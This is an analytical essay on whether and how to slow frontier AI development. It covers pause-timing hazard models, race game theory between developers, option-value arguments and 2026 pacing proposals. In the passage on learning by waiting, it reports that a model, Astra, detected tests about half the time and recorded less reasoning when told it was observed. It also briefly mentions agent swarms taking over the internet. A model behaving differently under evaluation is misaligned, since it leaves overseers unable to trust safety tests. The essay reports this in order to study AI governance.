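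Slowing down without learning anything therefore increases the danger. Suppose a company takes ten months to reach the next level. If the state hazard is 0.01 a month and the step hazard is 0.1 in total, the hazards add up to 0.2, giving an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the company takes twenty months, they add up to 0.3, and the chance rises to 26 per cent. The slower pace is safer only if the extra months of safety research reduce the total hazard by more than a third.

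Gan measures the value of a month's pause, in cumulative hazard avoided, as

safety knowledge gained × hazard still ahead − hazard of standing still.

The main scenario covers 18 months, from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. At the start, a month of research at the usual level adds 0.086 to safety knowledge, the hazard ahead totals 1.386, and running the current model for another month carries a hazard of 0.002. The net benefit of a month's pause is the first figure times the second, minus the third, which is 0.117. This benefit falls over time and becomes negative shortly before the sixteenth month, because by then the current model is dangerous to keep running and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. At the end, the hazard of merely having the strongest model is about 0.6 a month, so a one-month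 pause would carry more than a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe.

This appears to contradict Bostrom's advice to pause late. Gan tests Bostrom's reasons by letting safety research become more productive as models improve and early knowledge lose some of its value for later models. In the table, the company pauses for twelve months and moves the computing power it had used for stronger models into safety research.

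| Productivity of safety research by the end | Share of early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to begin the pause | Fall in the chance of catastrophe, pausing at once | Pausing at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times higher | 100% | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | 50% | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
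| Three times higher | 50% | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

A much later pause is best only when both changes occur together, and even then it adds only about three percentage points. Most of the benefit comes from pausing at all. Gan's "early" pause begins when AI can already automate software engineering, so the result doesn't show that an even earlier pause would be better. The two authors differ mainly on how dangerous it is to keep a powerful model while studying it, and on how much of what researchers learn from weaker models applies to stronger ones.

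### Eight per cent against seventy-five

Gan considers a company that spends a year using all its computing power for safety research, then develops stronger models at the original pace, a year late. Because computing power quadruples during that year, the company needs only an eighth of the total to keep up this pace, instead of half, and it puts the rest into safety. In this scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed.

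The 75 per cent figure applies at the main scenario's level of safety research productivity, but the 8 per cent figure applies when that research is only 69 per cent as productive. At equal productivity the gap would be wider, because full speed is even more dangerous when safety research is less productive.

Under this plan, customers receive no service for thirty months and lose 13 per cent of the value they would have had over five years. If the company could rely on the main scenario's productivity, the plan of this kind with the smallest loss would need only 7.5 months of initial safety research, and customers would lose 4.1 per cent.

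Gan also calculates when a government can't promise both a limit on danger and a limit on delay. The strongest model's state hazard is about 57 times the scenario's monthly limit, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. If all computing power goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole reduction takes about 17. If research is less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, even thirty months at that full allocation would not be enough, and no rule could keep both promises.

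All these results rest on the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. The group supplied the 18-month period, the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe and an estimate that strict safety rules would cut that chance to about 40 per cent. Gan represents those rules as a twelve-month pause at the start and sets the productivity of safety research so that the pause cuts the chance of catastrophe to 40 per cent. The model isn't independent evidence that a year's pause would help, because Gan built that effect into it. If the group's judgments are right, the model can still be used to work out other things, such as when to pause and how much customers lose.

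Gan also cites much lower forecasts: one group's 25 per cent chance of an AI takeover by 2100, and surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates range from 5 to 10 per cent. Lower estimates do not change the productivity requirements, but only because Gan lowers the monthly limit on danger in the same proportion. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard.

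### Waiting for improvement and waiting for news

In Binder's and Gan's models and Bostrom's basic models, waiting is valuable because safety improves on a known or assumed schedule. A planner could choose the launch date today and never reconsider it, like the investor who knew exactly how a project's value would grow. This is a sound reason to wait, but it isn't option value, because no new information could change the decision.

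Suppose a safe launch is worth 10, a catastrophe is worth −30 and never launching is worth 0. The risk of catastrophe today is 20 per cent, so launching now has an expected value of 2. Waiting a year subtracts 1 from the payoff.

| What the year brings | Launching now | Waiting | Quasi-option value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research certain to cut the risk to 10% | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| A test that will show the risk to be either 0% or 40%, with equal chance | 2 | 4 | 3 |
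| A test that will show it to be either 16% or 24%, with equal chance | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, the planner will launch next year whatever happens. In the second, research doesn't make the system safer, but she can cancel the launch if the risk turns out to be 40 per cent. In the third, she learns something about the risk but would launch either way, so waiting doesn't benefit her.

The argument that a delay will make AI safer requires evidence that researchers will use the time for safety work and that the work reduces the risk. To argue that a delay will reveal whether a system is dangerous, an analyst needs evidence that a test can distinguish dangerous systems from safe ones before launch. A delay may bring both benefits, but an analyst who assumes that the risk falls on a fixed schedule can't count option value as a further benefit of waiting.

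In one extension of Bostrom's model, the planner learns about the system's risk from tests. When the system is ready, its risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent. Each time safety work has removed another fifth of the risk, researchers run a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50 to 40 per cent. The planner should lower her estimate to 24 per cent if the system passes and raise it to 64 per cent if it fails.

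She now launches early if the system keeps passing its tests and continues the research if it keeps failing, rather than choosing a fixed date. Bostrom compares this plan with the best fixed pause without tests, so the difference is the value of information as defined earlier. He finds that tests always help, sometimes by shortening the wait and sometimes by lowering the risk at launch. The gain is small in percentage terms, partly because his tests are infrequent and can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one.

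In the adoption models of Acemoglu and Lensman, Gans, and Koh and Sanguanmoo, society or the firm also learns about harms over time or through use. The regulator in Gan's model, by contrast, has to commit to a rule before finding out how productive safety research is. If she could measure productivity during the first few months and the news was good, she could end the initial research phase after 7.5 months instead of continuing for the full year. That flexibility would have an option value, which Gan doesn't calculate.

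As with a pilot, the news has this value only if the people in charge are willing to act on it, which Bostrom also emphasises.

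## AI races in which every competitor bears the disaster

Unlike the planner in the timing models, AI developers in a race have to worry that someone else will launch first if they pause. The winner's mistake could also kill the losers, but in some models of AI races even a large shared danger does not make rivals wait.

The first of these models, in which teams can give up safety for speed, comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. The model also includes "enmity" between teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the 2016 paper, explains that a firm may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster.

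Suppose two teams have equal chances of winning a prize of 1. One can skip tests, which raises its chance of winning to 70 per cent if no disaster occurs but creates a 10 per cent risk of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. If that team places no value on a rival's victory, skipping the tests raises its expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If it values a rival's victory at 0.8, skipping them lowers its expected payoff from 0.9 to about 0.85. The shared danger therefore deters teams that place enough value on a rival's victory. But each team chooses only once, so the model can't show whether one would slow down after seeing another do so.

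### Why a larger disaster may not deter anyone

Tan, in a paper first circulated in 2025 and revised in May 2026, applies the theory of preemption to two rivals who can each deploy AGI at a cost of I. The AGI is safe with probability p. In that case it is worth V, and the follower gets a share S of this value. If it is unsafe, both rivals lose D, whichever of them deployed it. The leader and the follower can expect

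L = (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I,

F = SpV − (1 − p)D.

A rival would rather lead than follow when L is greater than F. The expected disaster, (1 − p)D, appears in both payoffs and cancels, so rivals race once V exceeds

I/((1 − 2S)p).

Deployment is worthwhile for the leader, after counting its own loss from a disaster, only when L is above zero, which requires V to exceed

(I + (1 − p)D)/((1 − S)p).

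The table uses a cost of 1, a winner who takes everything and an 80 per cent chance of safe deployment.

| Loss to each rival in a disaster, D | Rivals race once V exceeds | Deployment pays once V exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 20 | 1.25 | 6.25 |
| 200 | 1.25 | 51.25 |

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". When V is 3 and D is 20, for example, the leader's expected payoff is 2.4 − 4 − 1 = −2.6 and the follower's is −4, so each competitor would rather lead, even at an expected loss. A larger disaster widens this range without making anyone more reluctant to go first.

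Sharing the disaster can even make a competitor hurry. Suppose one developer believes that its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75 per cent chance. When the loss from a disaster, D, is 20, leading reduces the developer's expected loss by 1. That covers the whole cost of deployment, so the developer would rather lead at any positive V. Both developers may believe that their own system is safer, though at most one can be right.

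### What happens if the rival would also wait

Tan compares leading with following a rival who deploys. Both developers may also be able to hold back. The next table gives one developer's expected payoffs when V is 3 and D is 20. If both try to deploy, a coin toss decides who leads, and if neither does, each gets 0.

| | Rival holds back | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −4 |
| Deploy | −2.6 | −3.3 |

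If the disaster loss D rises to 200, deploying against a rival that holds back is worth −38.6, so a developer that expects its rival to hold back should do the same. It should still deploy if it expects its rival to deploy, because D cancels out of the comparison only in the right-hand column, where the rival deploys.

Tan replies that the race is already under way, so each side should take the other's acceleration as given. His conclusion follows from that assumption, but the model includes no reason why rivals who both expect to lose couldn't stop.

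The same comparison casts doubt on his prediction that a smaller AI disaster, or "warning shot", would do little to slow the race unless it changed the payoffs in other ways. Suppose V is 3 and both developers estimate D at 2. A developer that deploys alone then gains 1, so each deploys regardless of what the other does. After an accident that leads both to raise their estimate of D to 20, each would hold back if it expected the other to do the same.

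Tan acknowledges that he also leaves out the value of the option to wait. V follows a random walk in his model, but neither threshold depends on its growth or volatility. The higher threshold is the usual net present value rule with the disaster included, and even a developer without rivals may do better to wait after V passes it. For example, when V is 7 and D is 20, deploying now is worth 0.6. If another year of research would raise the chance of safety from 80 to 90 per cent, deploying next year would be worth 3.3 before discounting.

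### When the danger is large enough to permit restraint

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The country that develops AGI first gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a chance x, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both bear an expected loss c from the added danger.

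Against a rival that keeps to the normal pace, accelerating pays when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25 per cent, so that the left side is 2.

| Shared cost, c | Gain from accelerating if the rival doesn't | Gain from accelerating if the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 |

When c is 1, the countries face a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off at the normal pace. When c is 3, they face a *coordination game*, in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. The last column doesn't change with c, for the same reason that D drops out of Tan's lower threshold, so a larger danger makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

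Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also reject the prisoner's dilemma as a description of a race between states to build superintelligence. They call the race a trust dilemma, because a technology powerful enough to motivate it would also make it very dangerous.

Abraham and colleagues extend their model to repeated rounds, in any of which AGI may arrive. Suppose accelerating leaves a country 1 better off in a round when AGI arrives, while careful development leaves it 0.1 better off in a round when it doesn't. If each country commits to one pace for every round, restraint is stable while the chance of AGI arriving in a round is below about 9 per cent. The model keeps this chance constant, but the condition suggests restraint becomes harder to maintain as AGI gets closer.

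In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value, as in Tan's model.

### Firms that can see each other stop

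Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find that rivals stop if each can see whether the other has stopped. In their model, two firms advance their technology at the same speed until they choose to stop, and neither can restart. The hazard rate of a disaster rises or stays constant as the leading technology advances, and a disaster ends both firms' profits for ever. As with the lake's unknown threshold, only a further step can cause the disaster, so once both firms have stopped, they are safe and keep earning.

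Let g be the proportional rate at which a firm's profit grows if it continues while its rival stands still, and let λ be the hazard rate. Continuing for a short time dt raises all the firm's future profits by a fraction g dt, but carries a probability λ dt of losing them all. The firm gains by continuing if g is greater than λ.

Suppose two firms are level when they reach the point where g equals λ. If one stops, the other sees this and stops too, because it no longer gains by going on alone. Each firm therefore knows that it can end the race by stopping, and that if both continue, they face more danger without either gaining a lead. Fudenberg and Koh prove that neither firm goes beyond this point in any equilibrium.

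In one of their examples, better technology raises the value of a firm's market by 30 per cent a year, and the market share it takes from its rival adds another 50 percentage points when the firms are level. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 a year and grows at a continuous rate of 40 per cent. The table applies their formulas, treating their unit of time as a year.

| Stopping point | Hazard rate | Years of development | Chance of disaster by then |
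|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the two firms together | 0.30 | 1.0 | 22% |
| Earliest possible under competition | 0.43 | 1.9 | 44% |
| Latest possible under competition | 0.80 | 3.5 | 78% |

If the two firms chose together, they would ignore market share, since one firm's gain is the other's loss. When they compete, in one equilibrium both keep racing until the latest stopping point, and a disaster has probably happened by then.

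### Slow news and weak trust

Stopping is riskier when a rival takes time to notice it. Until then, the firm that stopped loses business to the rival, and the danger continues for both. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race forever and disaster is certain.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a constant hazard rate of 1 a year and an interest rate of 10 per cent. Stopping together is worth ten times a firm's current yearly profit, while racing for ever is worth 1.18 times that profit. A firm that stops while its rival never does gets 0.74 times that profit. A permanent race is then an equilibrium if detection takes more than 15 years on average, by which time disaster would almost certainly have struck. At a hazard rate of 0.6, the threshold falls to seven years. Greater danger makes stopping easier to sustain because it lowers the value of racing.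 Even with slow detection, there are other equilibria in which both firms stop.

A firm may also fear that its rival will never stop, whatever it sees. In the same example, with an average detection delay of two years, the outcome depends on the probability each firm assigns to its rival being willing to stop.

| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both firms always race until disaster |
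| 9% to 17% | Willing firms may all stop at once, or all race until disaster |
| Above 17% | Willing firms can stop at once, and a permanent race between two of them becomes less likely as trust rises |

At 50 per cent trust, two firms that are both willing to stop have at most about a 4 per cent chance of racing for ever. But at that level of trust, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one firm isn't willing to stop, in which case disaster is certain.

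In the low-trust case, firms behave much as Tan predicts. Each continues because it expects its rival to, although both would gain by stopping together. The main difference between the papers is whether one side's restraint can change what the other does. Tan assumes it can't, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can end the danger by stopping where its rival can see it. Firms in that model also keep earning after they stop, whereas Tan's rivals get nothing from AGI until one of them deploys it, and the loser gets little even then.

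Fudenberg and Koh cite remarks made in January 2026 by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined, Hassabis said "I think so". Amodei agreed, but added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. If they meant it, their companies face a coordination problem. But an executive who expects no agreement loses little by saying he would support one.

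Fudenberg and Koh's result also depends on the danger ending when development ends. If the hazard persists, they find that a firm compares its profit growth with λ′/(r + λ), where λ is the hazard rate, λ′ is its yearly increase and r is the interest rate. Suppose the hazard rate rises by one percentage point a year and the interest rate is 4 per cent. A firm with profit growth of 10 per cent would stop if the hazard rate were 2 per cent, but continue if it were 20 per cent, because it would then have less expected future profit to lose. If firms can restart development, the limit on the race no longer holds, and the threat of a rival resuming could make firms race for longer or stop earlier.

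### Liability, a shared prize and verification

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into discounting, the harm a developer's risk does to others, and the contest for the prize. Liability addresses the harm to others. In Tan's model, a penalty that only the leader pays doesn't cancel out. When the winner takes everything, a penalty of 2D for an unsafe deployment raises the racing threshold to the level chosen by a planner who counts the loss of D to each rival. When D is 20, that threshold is 11.25.

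Nobody could collect the penalty after human extinction, so Tan proposes that developers post collateral in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. His figure of 2D assumes a penalty paid only if the system proves unsafe, so a certain loss can be smaller and deter equally well. In the example, a certain loss of 8 would deter a developer as much as a 20 per cent chance of losing 40. Tan concedes that no developer could post collateral on the scale of global ruin, and that some might accept the loss to gain dominance.

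Sharing the prize makes it less important to be first. The follower's share that brings Tan's racing threshold up to the planner's is

S\* = (1 − p)D/(I + 2(1 − p)D),

which is 44 per cent when D is 20 and 49 per cent when D is 200. If the two rivals split the value equally, neither wants to pay for deployment, so each may wait for the other even when the system is safe. Tan sees extra delay as a useful margin for error. But the loser must also trust a winner who may by then be too powerful to hold to the bargain.

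Sharing the gains helps in the other models too. In the example from Abraham and colleagues, moving 3 of the winner's payoff of 10 to the loser reduces the gain from acceleration from 2 to 0.5, so a shared cost of 1 is enough to make restraint stable. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, competing firms would stop after one year, instead of up to 3.5 years, if a firm's market share no longer depended on its lead. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation, limits on resources, commitment devices and cautious public entry into the race can each improve welfare in some circumstances.

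Verification helps most when rivals would hold back if they knew the others were doing so. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, a country that sees its rival holding back still gains by accelerating. Over repeated rounds, it may hold back if its rival can detect acceleration and respond by accelerating too.

Tan expects that if inspectors prove a rival is years from deployment, the leader will have time for safety work, but if they prove the rival is nearly ready, a lagging developer could deploy an unsafe system first. He therefore recommends combining verification with a shared prize.

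Faster detection can also backfire when trust is low, because a firm then loses less by racing until it sees its rival stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, each firm believes there is an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. The firms can stop together if detection takes more than about 2.3 years on average. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, they always race until disaster. Stopping first is worthwhile only if detection takes less than seven months. The problem disappears once each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop above about 12 per cent.

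## The option-value argument for slowing frontier AI, premise by premise

The race models explain when developers can slow down together, but not whether the time gained would be worth having. Many people who want to slow AI appeal to option value. They argue that AI may bring changes nobody can undo, and that people should keep the decision open while they are still learning about it. In full, the argument has five premises:

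1. Some step in AI development would be irreversible.
2. Delay would reduce the uncertainty that matters.
3. What people learn could change the decision.
4. Delay can itself be undone, and it closes off less than it preserves.
5. Rivals will not take the step first.

The launch example from the timing models can show how firmly each premise has to hold. A safe launch is worth 10, a catastrophe −30 and no launch 0. Launching now, with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, is worth 2. Waiting a year for a test that will show the risk to be either 0 or 40 per cent is worth 4, which is 5 minus 1 for the delay.

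### What people proposed in 2026

A *pause* stops capability development for a time, while *pacing* slows it or ties it to safety conditions. *Pacing the Frontier*, which employees signed in July, says the world lacks the tools to slow frontier AI deliberately. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, which would create the option to pause or pace development, but it does not call for using that option yet.

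In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on developers to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He hoped this would gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities. His main worry is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and instead outlined a law that would impose a waiting period before a new frontier model could help build its successor. He suggests 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

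Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself. It has also moved the start of *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January, though small-scale research continues. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had already paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in the summer to tighten security and run more tests. OpenAI has since resumed the run.

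The most drastic proposal came in early October from more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere. Two of them described it in an interview with Nautilus. Under their "hardwired pause", factories would switch from making chips that can train new models to making chips that can only run existing ones. The pause would last about ten years and include both the United States and China.

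| Proposal or pause | Keeps open | Closes or uses up | What people could learn meanwhile | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for pacing | A coordinated slowdown later | Little beyond the cost of the work | Whether inspectors can verify a slowdown | The governments that support it |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | The choice to hold a model back before it helps build the next | Part of the lead over rivals outside the law | How each new model behaves | Congress |
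| Anthropic's delay | Training the next model with better security | At least six weeks of its lead | Whether its safety work is good enough | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's summer pause | Changing safeguards before training went on | A few weeks of its lead | How far it could trust its tests | OpenAI, which ended it |
| Hardwired pause | The choice, in the 2030s, of whether to build stronger models | Ten years of benefits from stronger models, and a quick restart | How existing models behave and affect society | The United States or China, by withdrawing |

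### Premise 1: an irreversible step

Developers can undo most of what they do. A company can delete a model it has trained or withdraw one that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall a model once thieves have copied its *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained system. In September Amodei warned that within six to twelve months, a swarm of misbehaving AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. Recursive self-improvement could be even harder to reverse if it left people with systems they no longer understood.

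The loss also has to be large. If people could limit the damage from a bad launch to 5 instead of 30, launching now would be worth 7 and waiting only 6. Waiting is better once the damage exceeds 20. The premise therefore gives stronger support for delaying particular steps, such as training a powerful model before its developer can protect the weights, than for slowing all AI work. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues similarly want any restrictions to cover only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.

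Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, objects that almost any large change is hard to reverse. If that were a good enough reason to wait, he argues, people should have delayed the industrial revolution, along with much social and moral progress. One reply is that the revolution's success doesn't prove caution would have been wrong at the time, because nobody in 1780 knew how it would turn out.

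That is true, but people in 1780 would still have needed a reason to think that waiting would help. Nobody was about to discover whether steam engines were safe for civilisation. Nobody yet suspected the most lasting harm, the build-up of carbon dioxide in the air. Many other harms appeared gradually, and Parliament could respond to them with factory laws. Barnett's objection defeats any argument from irreversibility alone. To answer it, a supporter of delay has to name something that people could learn about AI in time and that would change what they do.

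### Premise 2: learning by waiting

Amodei accepts that the main objection to this premise applied in the recent past. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. Studying them to learn about the dangers of later models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On this account, researchers have useful models to study today only because developers kept building more capable ones.

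He considers present models a "gold mine of insight", which is a reason to expect researchers to learn something from a slowdown now. But today's models may be poor guides to those of 2030, just as the models of 2023 were poor guides to today's. A ten-year halt to training would eventually run into this problem. Three people who proposed the hardwired pause suggest in Mint that there be scientific preserves under international control, where researchers could still use training chips for work they had declared openly.

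A waiting period suits this kind of uncertainty better because developers would keep building models but study each one before using it to build the next. The town with the polluted lake likewise paused after every step.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations of Anthropic's Claude models to reach the capabilities he fears. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to twelve weeks, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei wants.

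Progress would slow by less than that, because engineers would keep working and could use older models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports a finding by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If engineers worked half as fast without any AI, six of the longer waits would set them back six to nine months in total. The setback would be larger if future models sped up research more. Either way, the people examining a new model would have the full 60 to 90 days.

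They also need reliable tests. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI's newest model, Astra, could detect about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Repeating such tests for another year might reveal little. If u is the chance that a reliable test is ready in time, waiting in the launch example is worth 1 + 3u, so the developer should wait only if u is above one third.

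Amodei also expects researchers to use the extra time to improve *alignment*, which means getting models to behave as their developers intend. As in the timing models, safer systems would be a reason to wait that is separate from the option value.

### Premise 3: acting on what people learn

In the 2004 article "What Is Not a Real Option", the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal argue that the logic of options breaks down when a project's failure is hard to prove, because the value of a first stage depends on the company's willingness to abandon the project. An oil company can decide in advance at what price it will drill, and nothing it does will change the world price. But a company developing a new technology influences its own results and can change its aims. If the product disappoints, its managers can always propose another improvement or another market.

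AI development has the same weakness. When a model fails a safety test, its developer can adjust the model and test it again, and there is no obvious point at which to give up. Rodriguez says Astra's testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether it was safe, and that the company released it anyway. The summer pause may have improved Astra's safeguards, but on this account the test results didn't stop the release. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protection.

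A promise to stop is weak evidence if nobody can say what would trigger it. Anthropic, for example, has promised to extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that no outsider can check the original starting date, and that the company alone decides when its work is good enough.

If u is the chance of a reliable test and a is the chance that the developer would actually cancel after a bad result, waiting is worth 1 + 3ua. If both chances are one-half, waiting is worth 1.75, so the developer should launch now. If both are two-thirds, waiting is worth 2.33, which is slightly better than launching now.

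The best remedy is to set the conditions for stopping in advance and have someone else enforce them. Fist and colleagues propose that the government specify thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. According to Mynavi News, Amodei outlines a law that would let the authorities block the training or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, or whose safeguards are too weak for its capabilities. Such thresholds are hard to write. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. Inspectors could more easily check whether a company has secured its weights or kept to a waiting period, though neither check would directly show whether a model is dangerous.

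Option value is equally irrelevant to anyone who would never restart development. Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says that slowing down is not enough and the driver must stop. The danger may be great enough to justify stopping. Option value adds to his case only if some discovery would persuade him to resume development.

Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that AI can be built safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi objects that Amodei does not explain how the company would notice. He also asks whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. The answer would show whether Amodei objects to pausing itself or only to pausing alone.

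### Premise 4: what delay closes off

A company that pauses training can restart whenever it likes, but it can't recover the lost time. In the launch example, waiting is better only if a year's delay costs less than 3.

The most serious harm from slowing AI is the deaths that AI might have prevented. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Suppose stronger models would lead to a cure for a disease that kills a million people a year. If slowing AI by 18 months delayed the cure by 18 months, 1.5 million people who might have lived would die of the disease. Stronger AI might also protect people against other dangers, including attacks by carelessly built AI.

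This loss covers only the benefits that need stronger models. A slowdown at the frontier would leave existing models in use, and Rodriguez thinks people have barely begun to exploit them. The hardwired pause would also increase the supply of chips for running them. A catastrophe would harm the patients waiting for a cure too, so someone who cares only about them still has to compare the risk of delay with the risk of catastrophe.

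A pause could also make later progress more sudden. A commenter on the blog of the research group AI Impacts wrote that computing power will keep getting cheaper whether or not developers pause. If the amount that a given sum buys doubled every two years, a developer could buy 32 times as much after ten years, and might go straight to a model far stronger than any that researchers had studied. The hardwired pause would limit this jump by phasing out training chips. But if researchers found after three years that stronger models were safe, developers couldn't resume quickly, because manufacturers would first have to make the chips again. Training methods could also improve during the pause, and its proponents say in Mint that the pace of such gains would affect how long the pause could last.

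A lead over rivals is valuable partly because the leader can use it for safety work later. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones on average. If every American developer lost six weeks and Chinese developers lost none, the lead would shrink by about a fifth. The timing models give different results on whether those six weeks would be more valuable if used later.

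Finally, temporary controls may become permanent. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI start-up, who objects that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam also expects the largest companies to shape the rules and keep others out. Those who proposed the hardwired pause concede in Mint that existing developers could become privileged monopolists. Companies and agencies that benefit from a pause would have reason to prolong it. If k is the chance that a one-year delay never ends, waiting in the launch example is worth 5(1 − k) − 1, which exceeds 2 only if k is below 40 per cent. An expiry date would help if lawmakers had to vote again to extend the controls.

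Delaying a slowdown can also eliminate options. *AI breakout time a mechanism for an enforceable AI pause* argues that each new model speeds up work on its successor, so the later a pause begins, the less time a rule-breaker needs to reach dangerous capabilities and the less time inspectors have to catch it. Governments that let development continue, intending to stop it if things go wrong, may by then be unable to enforce a pause. *Pacing the Frontier* requests tools that would help preserve that option without delaying any cures.

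### Premise 5: rivals who may go first

Anthropic's rivals did not wait for it. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI developers increasingly believe they may soon need to slow down, but that any company would lose too much by doing so alone.

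The American and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, Nautilus reports. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump answered Amodei's September proposal by saying "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect an American monopoly. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes, but a hotline would not commit either country to slowing down.

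Suppose that if the developer in the launch example waits, there is a chance s that a rival launches at once, with a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe. The rival's launch is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2 to society. Waiting is then worth 4(1 − s) − 2s = 4 − 6s, which is more than the 2 from launching now only if s is below one third. If there is also a 60 per cent chance that useful news arrives and the developer acts on it, s must be below one sixth.

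But if the rival's system is exactly as safe as the developer's own, society gets 2 whichever of them launches, so it doesn't lose if the developer waits. The developer would lose profits, but that is a private cost. Preemption defeats the public case for delay only if the rival would build a more dangerous system or put it to worse use, as Amodei believes authoritarian states would.

If American AI developers slow down, Chinese developers may slow down too. American developers spend heavily to find out what works, and Chinese developers can follow more cheaply, partly through *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A ChinaTalk article cites an estimate that China's shortage of computing power would by itself leave it about 13 months behind, and that distillation recovers about half of that. If American companies held back new models for six months,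 Chinese companies would have less to copy. The article concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it, and that delaying releases would probably leave it intact. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) makes the same case for starting with domestic rules, and adds that the models and methods China could steal would also be less advanced.

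There is little evidence on distillation. This protection also weakens as the follower catches up, because a developer close to the frontier has less to copy. It might last through a delay of some months, but probably not one of ten years.

For a longer pause, each side would need to verify that the other had stopped. William Fithian, who co-wrote the hardwired pause plan, told Nautilus that training Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months, which would be very hard to disguise as other work. A single Dutch company makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. But the tools for checking what a chip is doing are still in development, and the plan assumes that both governments want to pause once they can be sure of each other.

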